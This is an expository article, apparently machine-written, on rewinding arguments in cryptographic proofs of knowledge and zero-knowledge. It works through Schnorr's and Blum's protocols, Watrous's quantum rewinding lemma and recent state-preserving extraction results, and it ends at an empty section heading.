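# Rewinding quantum provers and replaying AI provers: when a prover's state can be saved and questioned again

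## How rewinding a prover extracts a secret, and why quantum states resist it

In cryptography, a proof of knowledge is a protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier that it knows a secret, such as the private key that belongs to a public key. Cryptographers usually use rewinding to show that such a protocol works. They imagine running the prover, returning it to an earlier state and running it again with a different question. If the prover can answer both questions, someone with the two answers can compute the secret. The argument assumes that someone can save and restore the prover's state. This is possible with any ordinary computer, and so with an AI model, whose weights and context are ordinary data. But in general nobody can copy a quantum computer's state, and measuring the state changes it.

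### What it means for a machine to know something

Cryptographers say that a machine knows a secret if some efficient procedure, called an extractor, can get the secret out of it. They don't rely on the machine's output or a search of its memory, because a prover may use a key in every computation without printing it and may store it in scrambled form. The secret is called a witness, meaning a piece of data that makes a statement easy to check. A private key is a witness for a public key. A Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point of a network once, is a witness for the statement that the network has such a route. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff suggested this notion of knowledge in the 1980s. Bellare and Goldreich, in *On Defining Proofs Of Knowledge*, found the commonly cited early formal definitions inadequate for some of the applications they were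 used in and proposed a replacement.

A proof that a secret exists does not show that the prover knows it. In *Quantum Proofs of Knowledge* (2012), Unruh gives the example of Alice, who wants to convince Bob that she holds a signature from some authority without showing it to him. Proving that a valid signature exists would not help Alice, because one always exists as a mathematical object, whether or not anybody has computed it.

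The definition Unruh uses has one parameter, the knowledge error κ. For any prover that convinces the verifier with probability P ≥ κ, the extractor must output a witness with probability at least (P − κ)^d / p, where d is a constant and p grows only polynomially with the length of the statement. The definition requires nothing of the extractor when P is below κ, which allows for provers that succeed by lucky guessing.

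The extractor may exchange messages with the prover and rewind it, but may not look inside. Here Unruh follows Bellare and Goldreich, who hold that a proof of knowledge should capture what the interaction demonstrates. Unruh concedes that it is an open question, even for ordinary computers, why the extractor should be allowed to rewind the prover but not read its program. Unruh cares more about whether the definition is useful in larger security proofs, and a second example suggests that it is. Suppose the authority signs a statement of Alice's age, and Alice proves to Bob that she holds a signature on an age of at least 21. If she is younger and Bob still accepts with noticeable probability, then running the extractor on Alice would produce a signature that the authority never issued. That would be a forgery, so if forging is hard, Bob almost never accepts her proof. Nobody runs the extractor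 on the real Alice, because it is only a step in the argument.

### Two answers to one commitment

Most of these proofs are sigma-protocols, which have three messages. The prover sends a commitment, the verifier replies with a challenge drawn at random from a fixed set, and the prover sends a response. The three messages form a transcript, which is accepting if it convinces the verifier. A sigma-protocol has special soundness if anyone can efficiently compute the witness from two accepting transcripts that share a commitment and differ in the challenge.

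Claus Schnorr's proof of knowledge of a discrete logarithm is the standard example, and it can be shown with small numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 23, and the base is g = 2, which has order 11, so its powers repeat every eleven steps. The prover's secret is 7, and the public key is 2^7 = 128, which leaves remainder 13.

1. The prover picks a random number k, say 3, and sends the commitment 2^3 = 8.
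2. The verifier sends a random challenge c between 0 and 10.
3. The prover sends the response z = k + 7c, reduced modulo 11.

The verifier accepts if 2^z equals 8 · 13^c modulo 23. For the challenge c = 2, the response is z = 3 + 14 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. The check succeeds because 2^6 and 8 · 13^2 both equal 18 modulo 23.

This transcript does not reveal the 7, because the random k masks it. Anyone can produce the same transcript without the secret by first choosing the challenge 2 and the response 6, then computing the commitment that fits them, 2^6 / 13^2, which is again 8. A cheat who prepares a commitment this way can answer only the challenge 2, and so succeeds one time in eleven.

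The extractor takes a snapshot, a stored copy of the prover's complete state, just after the prover has sent 8. It asks the challenge 2 and gets 6. Then it restores the snapshot and asks the challenge 5, and the response is 3 + 35 = 38, or 5 modulo 11. Both responses contain the same k, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

secret = (6 − 5) / (2 − 5) = 1/8 = 7 (mod 11),

since 8 · 7 = 56 is one more than a multiple of 11. Two separate runs from the beginning would not have helped. Each would have had its own k, which makes two equations with three unknowns.

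Suppose that from the snapshot the prover answers a random challenge correctly with probability P, and that there are C possible challenges. The prover answers two independent challenges correctly with probability P². With probability P/C, the answers are correct but the two challenges are the same, which makes the pair useless. Each attempt therefore extracts the secret with probability P² − P/C = P(P − 1/C), which is positive when P exceeds 1/C. The knowledge error is therefore 1/C, here 1/11, the same as the success rate of the cheat above. If the prover answers correctly half the time, about one attempt in five extracts the secret, and the extractor can keep trying from the same snapshot. Chiesa, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments*, state the general rule that, for ordinary computers, collecting k accepting transcripts from a prover that answers a fraction ε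 of the challenges correctly takes k/ε runs on average, for any k.

Lecture notes from a cryptography course at Stanford contain the natural objection. If the extractor can learn the secret from the prover, why can't the verifier? The answer is that the verifier meets the prover in a live conversation and gets one response per commitment. Only the extractor can rewind. (A prover careless enough to use the same k twice would hand any verifier its key.)

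Schnorr's proof can serve only as an illustration here, because a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm can compute the 7 from the 13 directly, and can do the same for groups of realistic size. A quantum extractor could therefore find the witness without consulting the prover, as Unruh points out for the similar case of factoring. So the interesting quantum cases use problems that quantum computers are not known to solve.

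### The simulator rewinds for a different reason

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Cryptographers show this with a simulator, an algorithm that works without the witness (the prover's secret) and still produces what the verifier would have seen. Because this can be done without the secret, what the verifier sees cannot convey it. The simulator must work even if the verifier breaks the rules when choosing its challenges, so it rewinds the verifier, much as the extractor rewinds the prover.

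*Zero-Knowledge Proofs and String Commitments Withstanding Quantum Attacks* (Damgård, Fehr and Salvail, 2004) describes the procedure for a sigma-protocol that has one-bit challenges and is repeated many times. In each round, the simulator saves the verifier's state, makes up a transcript in the wrong order, as the cheat did, and sends its commitment. If the verifier replies with the challenge the simulator guessed, the simulator keeps the transcript and goes on to the next round. Otherwise it restores the verifier's saved state and tries again with a new transcript. With two possible challenges, this takes two attempts per round on average. With the eleven challenges of the toy example it would take eleven, and with the enormous challenge sets of practical signature schemes it would take too many to be feasible.

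A simulator does not need to remember anything from a failed attempt. It can therefore use what Unruh calls oblivious rewinding, in which whoever rewinds forgets everything learned since the point of return. An extractor has to remember the first response, because that response is half of what it needs. This difference hardly matters on ordinary computers, where a snapshot works for both. It matters a great deal in the quantum setting, where John Watrous's solution for simulators does not carry over to extractors, so Unruh had to find another for them.

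### Qubits, and why nobody can copy them

Understanding the problem requires very little quantum mechanics. *Quantum Cryptography Beyond Quantum Key Distribution* (Broadbent and Schaffner, 2015) briefly introduces the subject for cryptographers. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, has a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. If neither α nor β is zero, the qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1. A register of n qubits can be in a superposition of all 2^n strings of n bits.

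A computation changes such a state by unitary steps, which are linear, preserve lengths and always have an inverse. Measuring the qubit above gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The measurement leaves the qubit in the state that corresponds to the result, so the old α and β are lost.

By the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The proof uses the inner product ⟨ψ|φ⟩, which measures how much the states |ψ⟩ and |φ⟩ overlap. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Suppose one unitary step U could copy both states onto a blank register.

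U|ψ⟩|0⟩ = |ψ⟩|ψ⟩ and U|φ⟩|0⟩ = |φ⟩|φ⟩.

Unitary steps preserve inner products, so ⟨ψ|φ⟩ = ⟨ψ|φ⟩², and only 0 and 1 satisfy this.

The state |0⟩ and the even superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, for example, have inner product 0.71, whose square is 0.5. No machine copies both.

The theorem allows ordinary data to be copied, because different bit strings have inner product 0. It also allows someone who knows how a state was prepared to prepare another one. Damgård and colleagues note that regenerating a quantum memory from scratch is the only generic way to restore it, and that this may take too long to be useful. It may also be impossible, because nobody may know how the state was prepared. A dishonest party can enter the protocol with quantum data left over from an earlier interaction, and Watrous (2008), in *Zero-Knowledge Against Quantum Attacks*, insists that a security proof must cover this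 case.

### What reading a message does to the prover

If the extractor can't copy the prover's quantum state, it may still be able to work with the single state it has by taking care not to disturb it too much. How careful it must be depends on how predictable the measurement's outcome is.

If the likelier outcome of a measurement has probability 1 − d and that outcome occurs, the squared overlap between the old and new states is 1 − d. For pure states, which a single vector describes completely, the trace distance between the two is then √d. Trace distance runs from 0 to 1, and the probability that a later test succeeds can differ between the two states by at most this distance. For d = 0.01 the distance is 0.1, and for d = 0.0001 it is 0.01. Physicists call this gentle measurement. But if an outcome of probability 0.01 occurs, the state moves by √0.99, or about 0.995, and hardly any of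 the old state survives.

Suppose a prover succeeds 99 times in 100. Measuring only whether its response would satisfy the verifier is gentle, in the likely case that the answer is yes. But the extractor needs the response itself. If the prover holds an even superposition of a thousand acceptable responses, each has a probability of about one in a thousand, and reading any of them moves the state by more than 0.999. A prover can therefore be almost certain to convince the verifier and still be useless for a second question, because the text of its response is so unpredictable. Unruh's extractor avoids this damage in protocols where the commitment and the challenge leave only one acceptable response.

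### Running the prover backwards

Quantum mechanics does allow one kind of rewinding, which is to undo any unitary step U by applying its inverse, U†. Anyone who has the circuit for U can run U† by applying the inverse of each gate in reverse order. Unruh's definition of a quantum proof of knowledge lets the extractor apply U and U† and read and write messages, but not take snapshots of the prover's state.

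A prover that makes internal measurements or tosses coins is not unitary, so its steps have no inverse. Purifying the prover solves this by replacing each internal measurement with a unitary step that records the result in extra qubits that nobody reads. The purified prover's messages have the same probabilities as the original's, so the two are indistinguishable from outside. Unruh adds that the prover could have run itself in this form, so an extractor that runs it this way uses nothing the prover did not have.

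Running the prover backwards is still much weaker than restoring a snapshot, as a single qubit shows. Let the prover start in |0⟩, and let its step U be the Hadamard gate, which turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and is its own inverse. Without a measurement in between, applying the gate again brings back |0⟩ exactly. Suppose instead that the extractor measures the qubit after the first step and finds 0. Applying the gate again then gives (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, and a check for the original |0⟩ succeeds only half the time, because U† reverses the prover's step but not the measurement. In general, the squared overlap between the recovered state and the original equals the probability of the message that was read. Damgård and colleagues make the same point about the simulator, and observe that the recovered states get worse over successive rounds.

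A classical snapshot also survives a failed extraction, so an extractor that works one time in a hundred is good enough, because one can repeat it until it succeeds. In the quantum case, a single failure may destroy the data the prover started with, making it impossible to try again. Unruh's definition therefore only requires the extractor to succeed with some reasonable probability, while many classical definitions require it to succeed eventually.

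### Starting again from the beginning

An extractor can restart an ordinary prover with the same coin tosses, and it will send the same commitment as before. *Quantum Attacks on Classical Proof Systems* (Ambainis, Rosmanis and Unruh, 2014) explains why restarting is not a reliable way to avoid the damaged state of a quantum prover: its randomness comes from measurement, so there are no coin tosses to fix, and a restarted prover may not reach the same state. Purification removes the measurements inside the prover, but the commitment is a message that still has to be read, and reading it is a measurement. Suppose a quantum version of the toy prover holds an even superposition of all eleven commitments. If the first run gives 8, the second gives 8 again with probability 1/11, and in a group of realistic size the probability of a repeat is practically zero. Special soundness does not apply to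 two transcripts with different commitments, so the extractor has to read the commitment once, keep it, and rewind the prover only to the moment just after that reading.

Jeroen van de Graaf was the first to see the difficulty, in a doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal that later papers date to 1997 or 1998. It is separate from the better-known fact that quantum computers solve some hard problems quickly. A protocol may rest on a problem that no quantum computer can solve and still lack a security proof, because the argument that a prover who convinces the verifier could also solve the problem relied on a snapshot of the prover's state. For some years cryptographers mostly worked around this. Damgård and colleagues designed protocols whose security proofs need no rewinding, most of them requiring a trusted random string that both parties receive in advance. According to Watrous,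 nobody before him had shown that any protocol met the natural quantum definition of zero-knowledge without such restrictions, and it remained possible that none could.

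## Graph isomorphism and constant-round proofs: simulating a quantum verifier

Watrous settled the question by showing how a simulator can rewind a quantum verifier after a wrong guess, provided that the chance of guessing correctly does not depend on the verifier's quantum state. The simulator has to produce a conversation and a final quantum state for the verifier that could have come from an interaction with a real prover.

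### A proof about two graphs

Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. The renumbering is a witness, because anyone can check it. In *Quantum Proofs*, Vidick and Watrous (2016) explain the rewinding method using a proof system for this problem by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson. The prover knows a renumbering σ that turns the graph G₁ into G₀.

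1. The prover picks a random renumbering π, applies it to G₀ and sends the resulting graph H.
2. The verifier sends a random bit a.
3. The prover sends a renumbering that turns Gₐ into H. For a = 0 this is π, and for a = 1 it is σ followed by π.

With three points, let G₀ have the lines 1–2 and 2–3, and let G₁ have the lines 1–2 and 1–3, so that σ swaps 1 and 2. If π sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, then H has the lines 2–3 and 1–3. If the challenge is 1, the prover sends the renumbering that swaps 1 and 3 and leaves 2 alone, which turns G₁ into H.

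If the graphs are not isomorphic, H can match only one of them, so a cheating prover fails each round with probability at least one half. Its chance of passing forty rounds in a row is less than one in a trillion.

The classical simulator guesses and retries as before. It picks a random bit b and a random renumbering τ and sends H = τ(G_b), so that τ is the correct response if the verifier replies with b. Because the two graphs are isomorphic, a random renumbering of G₀ has the same distribution as a random renumbering of G₁, so H is independent of b. Whatever the verifier does, the guess is right with probability 1/2.

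A quantum verifier may start with a state |ψ⟩ that nobody can prepare again. The simulator can prepare an even superposition of both guesses and all renumberings, let the verifier act on H, and compute into a flag qubit whether the verifier's bit matches the guess. It then measures only the flag. If the guess was right, the simulator is done; otherwise, it must recover |ψ⟩ before trying again.

### What to do after a wrong guess

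Let Q be the whole circuit just described. It acts on |ψ⟩ and on a block of work qubits that start as zeros, and its result has the form

Q|ψ⟩|0…0⟩ = √p |good⟩ + √(1 − p) |bad⟩,

where the flag reads 0 in |good⟩ and 1 in |bad⟩. Watrous's rewinding lemma has one condition, that p lies strictly between 0 and 1 and is the same for every |ψ⟩. If it holds, a circuit about log(1/ε)/(p(1 − p)) times the size of Q turns a single copy of |ψ⟩ into |good⟩ with error at most ε. Vidick and Watrous give an intuitive reason. If the probability does not depend on |ψ⟩, then reading the flag reveals nothing about |ψ⟩, so the information in |ψ⟩ ought to survive somewhere in the other qubits.

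The procedure for one round is short.

1. Run Q and measure the flag. If it reads 0, stop.
2. If it reads 1, run Q backwards.
3. Flip the sign of every part of the state in which the work qubits are not all zero.
4. Run Q again and measure the flag.

After a failure the state is |bad⟩. Running Q backwards gives

Q⁻¹|bad⟩ = √(1 − p) |ψ⟩|0…0⟩ + √p |rest⟩,

where |rest⟩ has no part with all work qubits at zero. Step 3 turns the plus sign into a minus. Combining the two equations shows that Q takes |rest⟩ to √p |bad⟩ − √(1 − p) |good⟩, so the state after step 4 is

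√(1 − p) (√p |good⟩ + √(1 − p) |bad⟩) − √p (√p |bad⟩ − √(1 − p) |good⟩)
= 2√(p(1 − p)) |good⟩ + (1 − 2p) |bad⟩.

The flag now reads 0 with probability 4p(1 − p). Without the sign flip, step 4 would undo step 2 and return the state to |bad⟩.

For p = 1/2 the new probability is 1, so the graph isomorphism simulator guesses wrong at most once. For p = 1/4 it is 0.75. If the flag reads 1 again, the state is again exactly |bad⟩, so the simulator can repeat steps 2 to 4 with the same odds. The probability that it has still not succeeded after five retries is 0.75 · 0.25⁵, or about 0.0007.

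The second equation relies on the condition on p. Without it, the part with all work qubits at zero is generally |ψ⟩ with each component reweighted by its probability of failure. For example, if |ψ⟩ is an even superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩, and the guess fails with probability 0.1 on |0⟩ and 0.9 on |1⟩, the state recovered after a failure is proportional to |0⟩ + 9|1⟩. Its squared overlap with |ψ⟩ is only 0.61.

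In the approximate version of the lemma, p may depend on |ψ⟩ as long as it stays within δ of some fixed q. The procedure is the same, with T = log(1/ε)/(q(1 − q)) retries, rounded up, but the error grows from ε to ε + (4T + 2)√(2δ). For q = 1/2 and ε = 0.001, T is 28, and the extra term stays below 0.001 only if δ is below about 4 · 10⁻¹¹.

Cryptography can meet such a demand. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson also gave a zero-knowledge proof for showing that a graph's points can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours share one. The prover uses a commitment scheme, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. A commitment hides its content until the sender opens it, and the sender cannot open it to reveal anything else. The commitments make p nearly constant, because a verifier that could tell the guesses apart could also learn the hidden content. Any statement in NP, the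 class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, can be translated into a statement about three-colouring a graph. Watrous's lemma therefore gives every problem in NP a zero-knowledge proof that withstands quantum verifiers, if suitable commitments exist.

### The simulator has to forget

Ananth, Chung and La Placa (2020), in *On the Concurrent Composition of Quantum Zero-Knowledge*, describe the method as a recipe that starts from a classical simulator and checks that it has two properties. The probability that the simulator rewinds must not depend on the verifier's state, which is the condition on p again. When it rewinds, it must also forget everything that happened since the point it returns to. This second property makes the method oblivious. Steps 2 to 4 work because nothing outside the quantum state records what the verifier said in the failed attempt, except the one bit that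 marks the failure. Writing down the verifier's message would be a measurement, which Q⁻¹ cannot undo.

For graph isomorphism there is nothing worth remembering, but an extractor, which needs two transcripts, cannot work this way.

The first property can fail in less obvious ways. Ananth and colleagues consider a prover who talks to several verifiers at once, all controlled by one quantum adversary that decides whose turn it is. Whether a known classical simulator for this setting rewinds depends on which verifier has just sent a message. The adversary can, for instance, measure one of its qubits and call on the first verifier if the result is 0 and the second if it is 1, which makes the probability of rewinding depend on its quantum state.

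Their simulator cuts the conversation into blocks of fixed length. In each block it looks for a place where the prover committed to a bit and the verifier replied with a bit, and it rewinds the block if the two bits differ, which happens half the time. If an adversary arranges a block with no such place, the simulator tosses a coin and rewinds on one of the outcomes. This extra rewinding serves only to keep the probability of rewinding at 1/2 whatever the adversary does. The simulation works only if the number of verifiers has a limit set before the protocol is designed.

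### Simulators that need what they read

Playing forty rounds one after another is slow. If they were all played at once, the verifier would send forty challenge bits in one message, and the simulator would guess them all correctly with probability p = 2⁻⁴⁰. Rewinding does not help, because its running time also grows in proportion to 1/p. According to *Post-Quantum Zero Knowledge, Revisited* (Lombardi, Ma and Spooner, 2021), Watrous's proof covers repetitions of three-message protocols in which the verifier sends only random challenges of at most logarithmic length.

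Goldreich and Ariel Kahan had found a way to avoid the guessing for ordinary computers. In their protocol, the verifier first sends a commitment to its challenge, the prover sends the first message of a sigma-protocol, the verifier opens its commitment, and the prover responds. The protocol is constant-round, meaning that the number of messages stays the same however small the chance of cheating has to be. The simulator sends a throwaway first message, waits for the verifier to open the commitment, and reads the challenge. Then it rewinds the verifier to just after the commitment and makes up a transcript for that challenge. This simulator has to remember the challenge, so it fails the second of the two tests above.

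Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's proof that two graphs are *not* isomorphic has the same difficulty in a stronger form. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, renumbers it at random and sends the result, and the prover says which graph it came from. A prover with enough computing power can always answer correctly if the graphs are not isomorphic, and can only guess if they are. But a dishonest verifier could send some third graph and use the prover's answer to learn something about it. So the verifier must first prove that it knows a renumbering that leads from one of the two graphs to the one it sent. The simulator acts as an extractor for this inner proof. It extracts the renumbering, works out the right answer from it, and gives that answer to the verifier.

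In Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir's constant-round protocol for NP, the simulator also extracts information from the verifier and uses it in the rest of the conversation. In both protocols, the simulator must question the verifier several times and keep the answers without detectably disturbing the verifier's state, so that the conversation can continue. Before Lombardi and colleagues' work, nobody had a quantum simulator for either protocol, even under weaker definitions of zero-knowledge.

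### A verifier that mostly refuses to answer

For a time, such a simulator seemed impossible. In *On the Impossibility of Post-Quantum Black-Box Zero-Knowledge in Constant Rounds*, Chia, Chung and colleagues (2021) proved that NP has no constant-round zero-knowledge protocol with a black-box simulator that works against quantum verifiers, unless quantum computers can solve every problem in NP efficiently. Cryptographers generally assume they cannot. A black-box simulator may run the verifier forwards and backwards but may not read its program. The theorem applies to standard zero-knowledge protocols in which both the simulator's error and a cheating prover's chance of success are negligible (smaller than one over any polynomial). It covers proofs as well as arguments, which protect the verifier only against provers with limited computing power.

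The proof builds on a classical one by Boaz Barak and Yehuda Lindell. Both use a verifier that is honest except that it refuses to continue most of the time. For each sequence of messages it might receive, a random table says whether it answers, and the table says yes only with a small probability ε. If the verifier has to answer three times and ε is 1/100, one conversation in a million reaches the end. That is rare, but still frequent enough that the simulator must reproduce it. (If the number of messages grew with the security level, completed conversations would become too rare to matter, and so the theorem applies only to constant-round protocols.)

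Rewinding helps a simulator only if the verifier answers a second time from the same point. With a suitably chosen table, this almost never happens within a fixed limit on the simulator's running time. A simulator that still produces complete conversations must do so without useful rewinding, so it could take the prover's place with a real, honest verifier. If the statement is false, the simulator must fail, because otherwise the protocol would accept false statements. If the statement is true, it must succeed with noticeable probability, even without a witness, because the protocol is zero-knowledge. Running the simulator with the honest verifier is therefore an efficient way to decide whether the statement is true.

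The rewinding step fails for a quantum simulator, because one query in superposition can touch every sequence of messages, including the enormous number that the table allows. Chia and colleagues repair it by measuring a few of the simulator's queries, just enough to cover the conversation it finally outputs, and marking each measured sequence in the table as one that gets an answer. For all other queries they use an empty table, which allows no sequences. A simulator that makes q queries can distinguish the empty table from the sparse one with advantage at most 8q²ε.

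Like Barak and Lindell's theorem, this so far excludes only simulators with a fixed time limit. That theorem doesn't rule out classical constant-round protocols, because their simulators have a limit only on their *average* running time. Suppose the verifier in the non-isomorphism protocol completes its inner proof one time in a thousand. In the other 999 cases the simulator can stop at once, since a broken-off conversation is easy to imitate. In the remaining case it needs about a thousand further runs to get a second answer, which averages out to about one extra run per simulation. According to Chia and colleagues, quantum simulators cannot avoid the impossibility result by limiting only their average running time.

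Lombardi and colleagues trace the difference to how a quantum computer stops when its running time is not fixed in advance. It has to check after every step whether it has finished, and each check is a measurement. If the simulator needs ten steps on one part of the verifier's superposition and a thousand on another, its running time reveals which part it was working on, and the superposition collapses. Chia and colleagues built a verifier that can detect this collapse.

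Two approaches avoid the theorem by dropping one of its assumptions. Nir Bitansky and Omri Shmueli had already constructed, in 2020, a constant-round argument whose simulator reads the verifier's program. The argument needs encryption that allows quantum computation on encrypted data, and the known schemes of this kind rest on an assumption with little theoretical support.

The other route is to accept a less accurate simulator. In *A Black-Box Approach to Post-Quantum Zero-Knowledge in Constant Rounds* (Chia, Chung and Yamakawa, 2021), the simulator receives an accuracy ε and may take time polynomial in 1/ε, which makes the protocol ε-zero-knowledge. A slight variant of Goldreich and Kahan's protocol meets this definition. The proof borrows a trick from Bitansky and Shmueli, in which the simulator guesses in advance whether the verifier will refuse to open its commitment, then runs a procedure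 that works only if the guess is right. The guess is right about half the time whatever the verifier's state, so Watrous's lemma applies. If the verifier does open the commitment, reading the challenge may collapse its state onto the part that was going to open it, but a conversation with a real prover would have caused the same collapse.

The weaker definition still gives real protection. If a verifier can solve some checkable puzzle with probability p after talking to the prover, then an algorithm can solve it without the prover with probability p/2, say, in time polynomial in 1/p. Lombardi and colleagues object that when p is small, this algorithm can take far longer than the verifier, and they prove that some protocols satisfy the weaker definition but not their stronger one. Chia, Chung and colleagues proved that, unless quantum computers can solve every problem in NP, two kinds of protocol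 for NP cannot meet even the weaker definition with a black-box simulator: three-message protocols, and constant-round protocols in which the verifier sends only random challenges.

### Leaving the clock unread

Lombardi, Ma and Spooner kept the negligible error and the black-box simulator, but changed what it means for a quantum simulator to run in expected polynomial time. The impossibility theorem implicitly assumes a model they call measured-runtime, in which the machine checks a halt flag after every step. Their model, coherent-runtime, lets the simulator run such a procedure without checking the flag, while a counter tracks the running time in superposition. The simulator then uses the result and runs the whole procedure backwards, which erases the counter before it reveals anything.

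It is hard to decide whether this still counts as efficient, because a circuit for the procedure must allow for the longest possible run, which is exponentially long. Lombardi and colleagues argue for counting the running time of each part of the superposition separately. In each part, the procedure takes as many steps back as it took forwards, so the expected running time is twice that of the original procedure, plus whatever time the simulator spends in between. They also show that an ordinary circuit of size polynomial in 1/ε can approximate the computation to within ε, so the computation cannot break a scheme that resists all polynomial-time attacks. Each forward and backward pair must start with fresh work qubits, because running the procedure forwards, backwards and forwards again on the same ones would permit arbitrary exponential-time computation.

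Lombardi and colleagues answer the objection that nobody could build such a simulator with polynomial resources. They reply that the same holds for classical simulators if the error must be negligible, and that nobody runs a simulator anyway, because it is a thought experiment inside a security proof. It matters only that we can still reason about what such a machine cannot do. This reply seems right, but it relies heavily on the definition, which has turned out to be faulty. Kalai and Raizes (2026) report in a footnote to *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* that a bug in the definition was found by Lai, Tromanhauser and Spooner, who was one of the three people who proposed it.

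The bug affects the main theorems as Lombardi and colleagues stated them. In the coherent-runtime model, they proved that three protocols are zero-knowledge against quantum verifiers.

| Protocol | Condition |
|---|---|
| Graph non-isomorphism (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson) | none |
| Feige and Shamir, in one particular version | commitments that resist even somewhat more than polynomial-time attacks |
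| Goldreich and Kahan | commitments that hide their content perfectly or almost so, and are collapse-binding |

Collapse-binding means, roughly, that an efficient quantum party cannot tell whether someone has measured the content of its opened commitment. All three theorems are claims that an efficient simulator exists, so they depend on a sound definition of "efficient". Kalai and Raizes add that the other results are intact, including the extraction technique behind the first two theorems and the particular reversible circuit that Lombardi and colleagues used in their simulators.

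### Extracting a witness and giving the state back

A classical extractor for a sigma-protocol can find a witness with near certainty whenever the prover's first run is convincing. It runs the prover once, gives up if the prover fails to convince, and otherwise repeats with new challenges until it has a second accepting transcript. Unruh had asked whether a quantum extractor could do as well, because his own succeeds only with reasonable probability.

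Lombardi and colleagues call this property guaranteed extraction. Their extractor first obtains the prover's commitment, then runs the prover on a superposition of all challenges and measures only whether the verifier would accept. If the verifier would reject, the extractor stops. Otherwise it searches for a witness, and the probability that the verifier accepts but the search fails must be negligible. Measuring the challenge in the first run, as a classical extractor would, disturbs the prover too much to keep that probability negligible. Lombardi and colleagues prove that the search works in measured expected polynomial time for every sigma-protocol in which a fixed number of accepting transcripts yields the witness and an efficient prover cannot detect a measurement of its accepted response. The search repairs the prover's state between questions, using techniques that Chiesa and colleagues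 developed for Kilian's succinct argument.

Extraction may still leave the prover's state badly damaged. That is acceptable when the goal is only to show that the prover knows something, but a simulator has to continue the interaction. A state-preserving extractor must therefore produce a witness together with a transcript and a prover state that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from those left by one ordinary run. Lombardi and colleagues achieve this from guaranteed extraction in four steps, which begin once the single-bit measurement has returned "yes".

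1. Run the search for a witness as a reversible circuit, without measuring anything along the way.
2. Measure the witness.
3. Run the search backwards.
4. Measure the challenge and response, as an ordinary run would have done.

If only one witness exists, the measurement in the second step has only one likely outcome, so by the rule of gentle measurement it hardly changes the prover's state. Running the search backwards then returns the prover to its earlier state.

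In the non-isomorphism protocol, many renumberings may turn the graph the verifier chose into the one it sent, but the simulator needs only the bit that identifies the chosen graph. If the graphs are not isomorphic, that bit has only one possible value, so measuring it does not disturb the quantum state. For other protocols, Lombardi and colleagues have the prover commit to its witness at the start, so that there is effectively only one witness it can still open.

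The search in the third step has no fixed length, so its running time is left unmeasured. Some form of this is unavoidable, because if the four steps could run in measured expected polynomial time for this whole class of protocols, they would yield the simulators that Chia, Chung and colleagues ruled out.

Ananth and colleagues had reached a similar goal in 2020. They designed a new proof from which one can extract a witness with a probability negligibly close to the prover's chance of convincing the verifier, while leaving the prover's state almost unchanged. Their analysis needs only Watrous's lemma, but the number of messages in their proof grows with the security level. Lombardi and colleagues' technique works for existing protocols with three or four messages.

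Two papers from 2026 use a version of the technique that doesn't measure the witness. Kalai and Raizes study a client with an ordinary computer who stores encrypted data on a quantum server and later wants evidence that the server has deleted it. The server holds a superposition of two valid witnesses and has to prove that it knows one, using a protocol that leaves the superposition intact. The server could detect state-preserving extraction here, because an extractor that outputs one of the witnesses collapses the superposition. Kalai and Raizes run the extractor as a reversible circuit, check that it has found a valid witness without reading which one, and run the circuit backwards to return it. In their security proof, they also change a sign in the superposition before running the circuit backwards, and they show that the server cannot detect the change.

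An exact reversible extractor would be arbitrarily large, so the security proof uses an approximate one whose size is polynomial in 1/ε and which fails with probability at most ε. By the gentle measurement bound, extracting and returning the witness then moves the state by at most √ε. The choice of ε affects the length of the computation in the security proof but not the protocol. Since the argument works for every such ε, a deletion scheme of this kind still has negligible error.

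*The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, 2026) uses the same extractor for a more ambitious purpose. Its protocol lets a client without quantum hardware use an untrusted quantum server as if it were the client's own machine, with private quantum memory that persists between computations. The general security guarantee is again only approximate, and the simulator takes longer as ε shrinks. Kalai and colleagues identify one ingredient that would make the error negligible, and report that ChatGPT 6 has proposed a construction of it, which they are still evaluating.

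## Blum's Hamiltonian cycle proof: extracting a witness from a quantum prover

In 2012 Unruh showed that an extractor can get two usable answers from the same quantum prover if the protocol leaves the prover only one acceptable answer to each question. The main application was Manuel Blum's protocol, in which the witness is a Hamiltonian cycle.

### Locked boxes and two requests

Blum's *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (1987) describes the protocol using boxes that only the prover can unlock. In practice, commitments replace the boxes. Suppose a graph has four points and the lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–1 and 1–3, and the prover knows the cycle 1–2–3–4–1.

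1. The prover picks a random renumbering, say 1→3, 2→1, 3→4 and 4→2, and locks it in four boxes, one for each point. It also locks six boxes, one for each pair of points. A pair's box contains 1 if a line joins the two points in the renumbered graph, and 0 otherwise.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks to see either the graph or the cycle.
3. For the graph, the prover unlocks all ten boxes, and the verifier checks that they describe a correctly renumbered copy. For the cycle, the prover unlocks only the four boxes along the renumbered cycle 3–1–4–2–3, and the verifier checks that each contains 1.

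Neither answer alone helps the verifier find the cycle in the original graph. The first is a random renumbering of a graph the verifier already has, and the second is a random cycle through four points that doesn't show which points of the original graph they are. But anyone with both answers can undo the renumbering on 3–1–4–2–3 to get 1–2–3–4–1, so the protocol has special soundness.

A prover who knows no cycle can commit to either the real graph or a made-up graph that consists of a cycle, and passes only if the verifier makes the matching request. The chance of passing k rounds this way is 1/2^k. Blum points out that the three-colouring proof of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson needs about k·E requests for the same confidence, where E is the number of edges in the graph. Any statement in NP can be translated into one about Hamiltonian cycles, so an extractor for this protocol works for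 all of NP.

### The extractor, step by step

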